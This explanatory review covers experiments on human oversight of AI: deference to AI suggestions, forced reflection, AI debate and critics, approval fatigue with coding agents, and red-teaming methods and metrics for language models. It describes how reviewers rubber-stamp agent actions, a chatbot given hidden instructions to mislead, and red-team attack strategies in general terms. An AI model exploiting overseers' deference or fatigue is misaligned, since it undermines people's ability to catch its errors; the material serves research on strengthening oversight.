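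## Experiments with AI assistance and forced reflection

When an AI's outputs are too long or persuasive for people to judge alone, another AI system can suggest answers, split the task into parts or argue against the output. Alternatively, the interface can make people stop and think before they accept anything. Designers hope this help will improve people's analysis, but it could also lead them to defer, adopting an AI's answer without really checking it. Researchers can't tell which has happened from overall accuracy, because someone who always defers to an accurate AI will score well. They therefore need to look separately at the items the AI gets wrong.

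### Where people and models make different mistakes

Shi and colleagues did this by having AI models answer the same 3,957 items as their 416 human raters. The items came from eight datasets and included factual questions, reasoning problems, plans that might be unsafe, and conversations in which a model might be lying.

The researchers defined two measures for comparing a group of three raters with a model:

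- opportunity is the share of items on which the group is right and the model is wrong
- risk is the share of items on which the group is wrong and the model is right

Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect referee, who picked the right answer whenever either source had it, would be right on 78.0% of items (65.3% + 12.7%).

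Such a referee can outperform the better source by at most the smaller of the two measures. If the opportunity were zero, for example, people would never correct the model, and a developer could use the model's answers alone.

The models' errors also correlated less with people's errors (0.41) than with each other's (0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini). A second model is therefore a less independent check than a group of people, even if it is about as accurate.

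### Candidate answers and subtasks

The researchers then tried two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence, so that raters couldn't just pick the answer with the highest confidence. In the other, Gemini broke the item into subtasks, filled in the answers it had high confidence in and left the rest to the rater, who could edit everything.

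| Group accuracy | Candidate answers, compared with Sonnet | Subtasks, compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% unaided, 61.7% assisted | 62.5% unaided, 64.5% assisted |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% unaided, 20.6% assisted | 36.2% unaided, 21.8% assisted |
| Items the model got right | 7.3 points higher with assistance | 11.5 points higher with assistance |

Groups with candidate answers are nearly as accurate overall as unaided groups, but they correct far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet gets about 347 wrong. Unaided groups correct about 127 of those, while groups with candidate answers correct only about 71. The assisted groups make up most of the difference by answering about 48 more of the items that Sonnet gets right correctly, but this doesn't help a developer who already has Sonnet's answers.

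This pattern could be dangerous in safety work. On a dataset of detailed plans, unaided groups judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for groups given candidate answers and 84.9% for groups given subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance, so assisted groups were apparently more willing to call a plan safe.

Hiding Sonnet's ranking did not stop raters from choosing its top candidate. When that candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on the lie-detection dataset, and 16% on a dataset of preferences between replies. Choosing at random from the three candidates would have succeeded a third of the time. Sonnet's rationale for its top candidate may have been more convincing, or raters may have found the same wrong answer tempting.

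On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Raters therefore mostly reviewed its answers, although the method was supposed to reserve the uncertain parts for them.

Splitting a task into subtasks can also distract people from its purpose. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yuzheng Xu and others in which subtasks helped people with factual and reading questions but failed completely on detecting deception. The subtasks drew attention to what a conversation was about and away from whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Rubrics can also misdirect attention when they list the wrong things to check.

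The effects also varied greatly between datasets. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on 120 questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, for which the assistant had no access to web search.

### Why these comparisons are only observational

Shi and colleagues stress that their comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused the differences. They collected the data for each condition in a separate study, and their records don't establish that people were assigned at random. On the dataset of plans, 11 people made all the unaided judgements, while 43 made the judgements with subtasks. A few unusually careful people in the unaided group could have made assistance look harmful.

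The design also can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because only Sonnet supplied candidates and only Gemini supplied subtasks. The researchers sorted items by whether the model was right when it answered alone, but the advice a rater saw could differ from that answer.

Unequal numbers of votes per item can distort comparisons between assisted and unaided people. The researchers had earlier made this mistake by including old ratings, collected before they built their platform, in the unaided condition. This gave the unaided condition 7.26 votes per item on one dataset, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted conditions. Larger groups vote more accurately, so unaided people seemed to do better than assisted ones. The apparent effect reversed when the researchers removed the old ratings.

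They also tested rules that chose between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing confidence. They tried 260 configurations. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. Choosing correctly between the two answers would have raised accuracy, but they could not tell from confidence which one to choose.

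### Adopting an AI's answer without scrutiny

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence of deference. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They propose that AI can act as a third system of thought, which people may use in place of both their intuition and their analysis.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

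People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than those working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

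The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind most easily, so some people would have given it anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because it compares people who had access to a mistaken chatbot with people who had no chatbot.

Deferring to the deliberately unreliable chatbot could also have been reasonable for someone who expected it to be reliable. An overseer's situation is different because the job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

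In a second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy on puzzles the chatbot got wrong from 20.4% to 12.1% among those who consulted it at least twice. People who hardly used the chatbot also did worse under time pressure, as earlier research on such puzzles would predict.

In a third experiment with 450 people, some received a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

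Payment and feedback raised people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong from 30.7% to 45.5%. However, people with the same payment and feedback got 64.2% right on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot. The payment and feedback therefore reduced the harm from the chatbot's wrong answers but left much of it. We can't tell from the experiment whether the money or the feedback mattered more, and most overseers get little feedback.

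Some people are more likely to defer to AI than others. Participants who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people from the United States Military Academy were less prone than the general public to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The paper suggests that training can reduce the bias, though the two groups probably differed in other ways.

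The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An oversight team can change all three.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of AI advice, such as requiring people to answer before they see it. The idea came from medicine, where hospitals have used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors reconsider a first impression. In Hammond's terms, it is meant to induce analysis by changing the order and timing of a task.

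Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forced reflection in a meal-planning task. The analysis included 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

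| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | No suggestion shown | 64% | 48% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, forced reflection more than tripled the accuracy of people who saw the AI's advice, but it closed less than half of the gap between them and people who had no AI. It also seems to have made people reject some good advice, because accuracy across all meals was almost the same as when the suggestion appeared at once.

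The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer answering first to a delay or an extra click. But answering first has a separate advantage for oversight, because it gives the developer a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them.

The method's drawbacks in the meal experiment were milder than the trade-off described in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which people make better decisions but find the interface frustrating. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were too small to rule out chance.

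Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what worked. Those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong. A developer who chooses the oversight interface that overseers prefer could therefore end up with the one that makes them defer to the AI most.

A 30-second wait on each of 100 items adds 50 minutes to a grader's day, and the earlier evidence on compulsory pauses suggests that much of this time would be wasted. It is probably better to force reflection only on items where a wrong verdict would do serious harm.

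Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly among people who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking. The meal experiment may have gone better because anyone can look at a plate again and notice the rice, while someone judging a patient's future behaviour may have no better evidence to turn to.

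*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. If an AI monitor reports that an agent contacted a forbidden server, a link to the relevant log entry lets the reviewer check in seconds. A paragraph explaining why the agent's behaviour was acceptable saves no work, because the reviewer still has to read the log to check it.

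Another option is to provide evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite work by Rishub Jain and others in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Like forcing, this requires people to reach their own judgement, but it also gives them better material to base it on.

### Debate as a judging format

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The judge can check whether one side's claims survive the other's objections instead of assessing an answer from scratch. That should encourage analysis, although a judge could also reward the side that sounds better. The experiments below measured verdicts and confidence, so they don't show whether judges analyzed the arguments or rewarded the better-sounding side.

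*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Non-expert judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

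Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which might be wrong, while the judge questioned it. Accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gain from debate may overstate how much the debates helped judges. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject, and those in the debate condition started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. If the debates had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Their final accuracy was about 8 percentage points above guessing and 9 points above that of judges in the consultancy condition. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due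 to chance.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, about which many already had strong views. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

Carro and colleagues describe a pattern in the mixed results of earlier debate experiments. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. But short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions when the judges lacked full access to the text. When AI judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. Debate may therefore help more by bringing out facts the judge lacks than by improving how the judge reasons about known facts.

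The 2026 experiments also tested ways of combining judges' verdicts. Small groups that voted after reading a debate reached 62.5% accuracy. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%, but the difference is too small to show that weighting helps. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked the debate over and 62.2% afterwards. An oversight team could therefore collect verdicts separately, without having the judges discuss the debate.

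Confidence after a debate was fairly informative about whether a verdict was right. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Confidence can therefore help in choosing which verdicts to recheck, but about a quarter of the confident ones were still wrong.

Replacing human judges with weaker AI models may remove the benefit. Debate helped some AI judges in these experiments but made others worse. The accuracy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

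### Two-sided arguments and AI critics

Developers can also show arguments for both answers without having the two sides respond to each other. The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested this with 192 people, who each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult an AI model that, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

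The arguments made people move less towards the model's answer and improved their accuracy when it was wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, at 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The model alone scored 75%. People's stated probabilities also became less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without (lower is better).

These results suggest that seeing both sides makes people doubt good answers as well as bad ones. That could be worthwhile when a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm. It would probably do more harm than good in routine grading, where the model is usually right and each needless correction adds an error to the training data.

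The researchers also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people talking with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded simply by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy stops working as an oversight method once the model can correctly answer nearly every question its overseers can.

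Some participants did find the model's errors by reasoning. Of 72 conversations that ended in a right answer although the model's original answer was wrong, in 40 the participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together information from several questions. Training overseers in this kind of questioning might help, but the participants had already received advice on how to do it and still did slightly worse overall than the model.

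An AI critic gives the judge a narrower task than a debate does. The critic points out possible faults in an output, and the judge decides whether each objection is valid. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses such a format, showing the judge a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's stance or argument. Its judges were AI models, so it offers little evidence about how people respond to critics.

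The best-known example with human reviewers is CriticGPT, a model trained in 2024 to find bugs in AI-written code. According to Shi and colleagues, it made individual reviewers better, but reviewers working with it did no better than the critic alone. Reviewers who work from a critic's list of faults may spend less time looking for faults the critic missed. A developer could measure this by planting faults that the critic is known to overlook.

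### What happens when people review AI all day

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but overseers may do the same task for months. Users of AI agents already face a version of this problem, because an agent may ask permission before each command or file change.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with people's files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often a person's review prevents harm.

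Part of the problem with the uninformative requests is how they were displayed. They typically showed the command the agent wanted to run, but not what it would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Showing which files would change and whether the user could undo the change would make the decision easier to analyse.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. The paper warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A developer who trains a model on these approvals as if each were a considered judgement could therefore be rewarding actions that nobody really checked.

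People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. The data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

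Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight gradually weakens the abilities it depends on. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation", in which operators lose practice as a machine takes over more of the work, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. They base their argument on earlier research on automation and AI use, and report no new experiment on overseers.

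The paper recommends rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their skills and adding deliberate friction at important points. The friction needs to be used sparingly, because people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. If a forcing design appears before every action, people could start clicking through it without thinking.

Trying to check everything can be discouraging too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as learning the AI's weaknesses or focusing on borderline grades. The researchers did not measure which approach caught the most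 errors.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month follow-up in real work with eight tutors on a university statistics course, who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor was to read at least five conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant had behaved. The researchers observed weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

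The workload was manageable, but the tutors found it repetitive, and one said it felt "like a chore". They could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. They also disagreed about what good behaviour was, and one tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. More time or a forced pause would not have fixed that inconsistency, because the tutors lacked a shared standard.

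In the ninth week, the researchers added features that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their feedback. They also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

The changes had mixed results. Tutors liked sharing odd conversations with one another, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But they still doubted that their work had much effect. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for the lack of a visible link between an overseer's feedback and the system's behaviour. The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, and it recorded how the work felt, so it can't show whether the tutors became better at finding faults.

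The filter was one of the most popular changes because it let tutors choose conversations that interested them. That may have kept them engaged, but it could also leave dull conversations unread, even if one contained a serious fault. A developer could let overseers choose part of their queue and assign the rest at random, which would preserve some variety and still give an unbiased estimate of how often the system fails.

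## Red-teaming: evidence from exercises, interviews and simulations

Red-teamers face much the same choice as those tutors, between what interests them and what nobody has checked yet. Red-teaming also combines several jobs, and Hammond's list of task properties suggests that they call for different modes of thought:

- Thinking of something to try probably favours intuition, because many features of a system could matter and nobody has a rule for producing good ideas.
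- Following a lead mixes the two modes. A red-teamer senses that a reply came close to a failure, then changes one thing at a time to find out why.
- Covering the risks systematically calls for analysis, because someone has to list what needs testing and keep track of what remains.
- Judging whether a response is harmful calls for analysis when a written rule settles the matter, and for more intuition when the harm depends on tone or context.

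None of the studies below measured which mode red-teamers were using, so they support this division only indirectly.

### Hunches and experiment

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave, from corporate researchers to hobbyists. The interviews were in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. One participant described relying on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another would spend an hour or two in what felt like a trance of trial and error. Most participants used each reply to decide what to try next, and stopped when the output seemed good enough.

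Quick feedback should help such hunches improve, though frequent changes to the models make this harder. The interviews can't show how often hunches were right. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of breaking models, and such people probably share their successes more often than their failures.

One of the more systematic participants made a spreadsheet with approaches along one side and characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity along the other, then tested the combinations. A grid like this makes coverage an analytical task, since anyone can see which combinations are untested. Most participants kept no organised record of their attempts, although many thought they should. Without a record, a team can't tell what it has already tried or how many attempts failed before each success.

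However, a team could fill in every cell of its grid and still miss problems that users encounter, if the grid's headings don't cover them. *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, reports that few red-teamers used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers.

### Open and guided exercises with people

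In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 university students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot. Most had never red-teamed before. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI assistance, and about half had the assistance first. One AI agent suggested things to try, another pointed out possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and a third drafted the student's report.

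| Measure | Alone | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Replies rated as high or critical severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with assistance, six had a lower one, and the other 35 had no successes either way. Individual students tried a wider range of approaches with assistance, but the group's overall coverage did not grow, because students had between them already tried every strategy and targeted every type of failure without assistance. Suggestions may therefore be more useful to a lone red-teamer than to a large team.

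Twenty-four students said the suggestions led them to ideas they might not have had otherwise. But some found that the suggestions narrowed their thinking, and one began writing attempts in the same style. Students' own attempts succeeded more often when assistance was available (12.9%) than when they worked alone (4.4%). The students may have learned from the examples or become quicker to call a reply a failure.

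Help with judging seems to have replaced some of the students' own thinking. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. When the AI flagged a reply, the type of failure in the student's report matched the AI's choice 96% of the time. This may overstate their agreement with the AI, because it flagged 275 of 310 replies and the students recorded only 51 successes. Many students may have rejected the AI's verdict but left its category in place.

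Guidance can also take time away from recording findings. In *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025), 24 people looked for problems in an image generator, first with a plain interface and then with versions that added a visual outline of the images' contents, AI suggestions or both. People considered more criteria with guidance, but they bookmarked fewer findings per request to the generator (0.8 with full guidance, 1.2 with the plain interface). Some liked the outline because it made them look at details they usually ignored, while others felt that it pressured them and restricted their exploration.

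Everyone used the plain interface first, so there may have been less left to find by the time they used the guided versions. One experienced participant thought this order had helped him. He said that if he had started with a guided version, he would probably have relied on the AI and missed what he noticed by examining the images himself.

The best evidence on following leads comes from a very small study. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) observed 11 industry practitioners using software that generated attempts from short briefs they had written. Practitioners who edited the generated attempts more had more successes (a correlation of .79), while those who wrote more briefs had fewer successes (−.68). Persistence may have led to more successes, but a promising reply also gives someone a reason to keep editing. Either way, people can't pursue a near miss if the session makes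 them move to a new topic after every attempt.

### Instructions built from parameters

Organisers who want to control coverage can write more specific instructions. A well-known example is STAR, a method that Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tested at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program assembled the instructions for each conversation from up to five parameters:

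- the safety rule that the red-teamer should try to make the model break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as entertainment or a search for information
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

Random combinations of these values kept people from all returning to the easiest failures. Attempts under the rules on hate speech and stereotypes were spread fairly evenly across groups, except for a few from which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people.

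To study coverage more broadly, the researchers compared STAR with two earlier exercises with more open instructions, one run by Anthropic and the other held at the DEF CON hacking conference. They also included real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them into 20 clusters by theme. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

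| Share of conversations | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias (two clusters) | 42% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data (two clusters) | 0.4% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations (one cluster) | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Three largest clusters combined | 56% | 52% | 43% | 55% |

STAR's instructions clearly steered people towards the intended topics, but they did not produce a more even spread overall. STAR's three largest clusters contained a slightly greater share of its conversations than the three largest in either earlier exercise. Red-teamers in the earlier exercises, who had open instructions, also concentrated on a few themes, including some that the organisers had not singled out.

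All three exercises largely missed the most common theme in the conversations that users flagged. Ordinary requests for advice may seem too dull to attack, or organisers may not have thought of them as a risk. The comparison is limited because the exercises used different people and models, and nobody randomly assigned red-teamers to open or specific instructions. Weidinger and colleagues warn that tight instructions may prevent experts from using what they know, and suggest giving them the parameters as starting points instead.

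### A third rater for disagreements

STAR made judging a separate task from red-teaming. Many participants did both, but the annotators of a conversation had never seen it. Two people rated whether each conversation broke the rule, using a four-point scale from definitely broken to definitely not broken, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave a separate rating and explained it. The researchers kept all three ratings.

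This threshold misses some important disagreements. If one annotator chooses "probably broken" and the other chooses "probably not broken", they disagree about whether the model broke the rule, but they are only one point apart, so the case isn't sent to an arbitrator. The case would go to an arbitrator if the first annotator had chosen "definitely broken", because they would then be two points apart. A team that needs a yes-or-no answer could send these smaller disagreements about the verdict to a third rater as well.

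Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .50 on the full scale and .47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. They read a sample of the explanations and found that arbitrators typically weighed both arguments. But the researchers had no answer key, so they couldn't measure whether arbitration made the final verdicts more accurate.

The written reasons also revealed problems with the instructions. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule, and about whether to blame the model when the red-teamer had tricked it. A clearer rubric could settle all such cases in advance, rather than one at a time through a third opinion.

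The number of attacks counted as successful also depended on who judged the conversations. When a conversation targeted a demographic group with hate speech, members of that group judged the rule broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other people. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references, which outsiders may not recognise.

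### Simulated red-teamers and the wording of instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 on red-teaming by people and 190 on automated methods. The instructions in these works differed along thirteen dimensions, including their length, how precisely they named a risk, whether they included examples or a definition of harm, and the payment offered.

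The researchers then had an AI model rewrite five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers. It rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The broad versions named only the kind of harm, the middle versions named a subtype, and the specific versions added one particular harm within that subtype.

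An AI model produced 100 attempts from each set and refined them. The researchers ran these against five target models, for 22,500 attempts in total, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attempt succeeded.

| Success rate by harm | Broad | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
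| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, very broad and very specific targets produced more successes than moderately specific ones. But the advantage of very specific targets came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell steadily as the targets became more specific. Organisers therefore shouldn't avoid moderately specific targets as a general rule.

Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% versus 18.7%). This evidence is weaker than the evidence on specificity because it comes from comparing the five original texts, which also differed in other ways, rather than from adding or removing examples and definitions.

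Models did all the probing, so these results are not direct evidence of how people think. Some of the likely causes may not apply to people. For instance, Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may trigger a model's safety refusal, but a definition might help a human red-teamer recognise failures. Examples could help people get started, but they could also lead them to copy, as the AI's suggestions did for some of the students.

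The simulation gives organisers a reason to publish their instructions. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. So if a developer reports fewer successes than last year, the system may be safer, or the organisers may have asked for something harder to find.

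### Successes, coverage and accurate harm labels

A count of successes doesn't measure how much of the risk a team has covered, or whether the team judged the replies correctly. Suppose a developer lists eight risks. One team records 40 successes, all variations on a single fault, and outside experts later confirm 20. Another team records 12 successes across six of the risks, and the experts confirm 11. The first team has more confirmed successes, but the second covered six times as many risks and judged replies far more accurately.

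Payment can widen this gap. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that some crowdworkers reused one template with small changes, which let them complete more tasks in the time available. They gave little thought to whether the attempts were useful.

Errors in judging can also distort the success rate itself. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express this with a formula, which in simplified notation is:

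recorded success rate = d·h + f·(1 − h)

Here h is the share of replies that are harmful, d is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags.

In one example, half of the replies from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. If the judge flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second, the recorded attack success rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The second system then looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on its replies.

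The same formula shows why the students' results are hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's replies were harmful in both conditions. If students working alone noticed 40% of the harmful replies and raised no false alarms, they would record a 4% success rate. If assisted students noticed 90% but also flagged 6% of the harmless replies, they would record 14.4%. These invented figures almost match the real results, even though they assume the assisted students' attempts were no better at producing harmful replies. Park and colleagues recommend having experts re-judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

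A success can also be meaningless if the request was never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published test with reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy supposedly prohibited. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

A red team's success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, a team that makes 20 attempts and counts any success will succeed about 88% of the time. The 10% and 88% figures describe the same weakness, so a report should state how many attempts each team had.

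An individual finding is still just as valuable, because one confirmed failure proves that a system can fail in that way, whatever the success rate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) concludes that in every case studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Problems arise when developers use a collection of such findings to compare systems or to argue that no other faults exist.

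### A session with separate phases

Developers can handle these different demands by separating them in time. Suppose a developer wants six red-teamers to test an AI travel assistant. The developer is worried about four risks: leaked personal data, unauthorised purchases, discrimination and dangerous advice. Customers use the assistant to plan trips, book them and make complaints. Combining the four risks with the three uses gives a grid of 12 cells. The developer should check the grid's headings against real complaints from users.

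The session begins with a 60-minute open phase. The red-teamers see the rules on what they may do, but not the grid or any AI suggestions. They try whatever seems promising and can stay with a lead for as long as they like. The software records every attempt. For a random sample of attempts, the red-teamers also estimate how likely the attempt is to work before they see the reply, so the team can later check how accurate these hunches were.

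The session leader then places the attempts on the grid. Suppose the team has made 60 attempts, but 48 fall into three cells and five cells are empty. A guided phase then runs for another 60 minutes, in which a program randomly assigns people to the neglected cells, with a target of ten attempts in each. People can see AI suggestions once they have tried an idea of their own.

Ten failed attempts don't show that a cell is safe. If each attempt had a 10% chance of exposing a fault, all ten would fail about 35% of the time. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing the fault would drop to about 4%. The final report should therefore give the number of attempts in each cell instead of just marking it as covered.

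Other people judge the replies the next day, without knowing who made each attempt or in which phase. They use a rubric and judge both the replies that red-teamers reported and those they dismissed, since a red-teamer can overlook harm. Two people rate each reply separately and give reasons, and a third decides if their verdicts differ. The organiser mixes in some replies whose verdicts experts have already settled, to estimate how often the judges miss harm or raise false alarms.

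Assigning people to discuss one another's findings is probably better than relying on volunteers. *WeAudit* (2025) studied a system in which users could hold such discussions, but only 43 of the 164 reports received comments.

The evidence for these steps varies considerably.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
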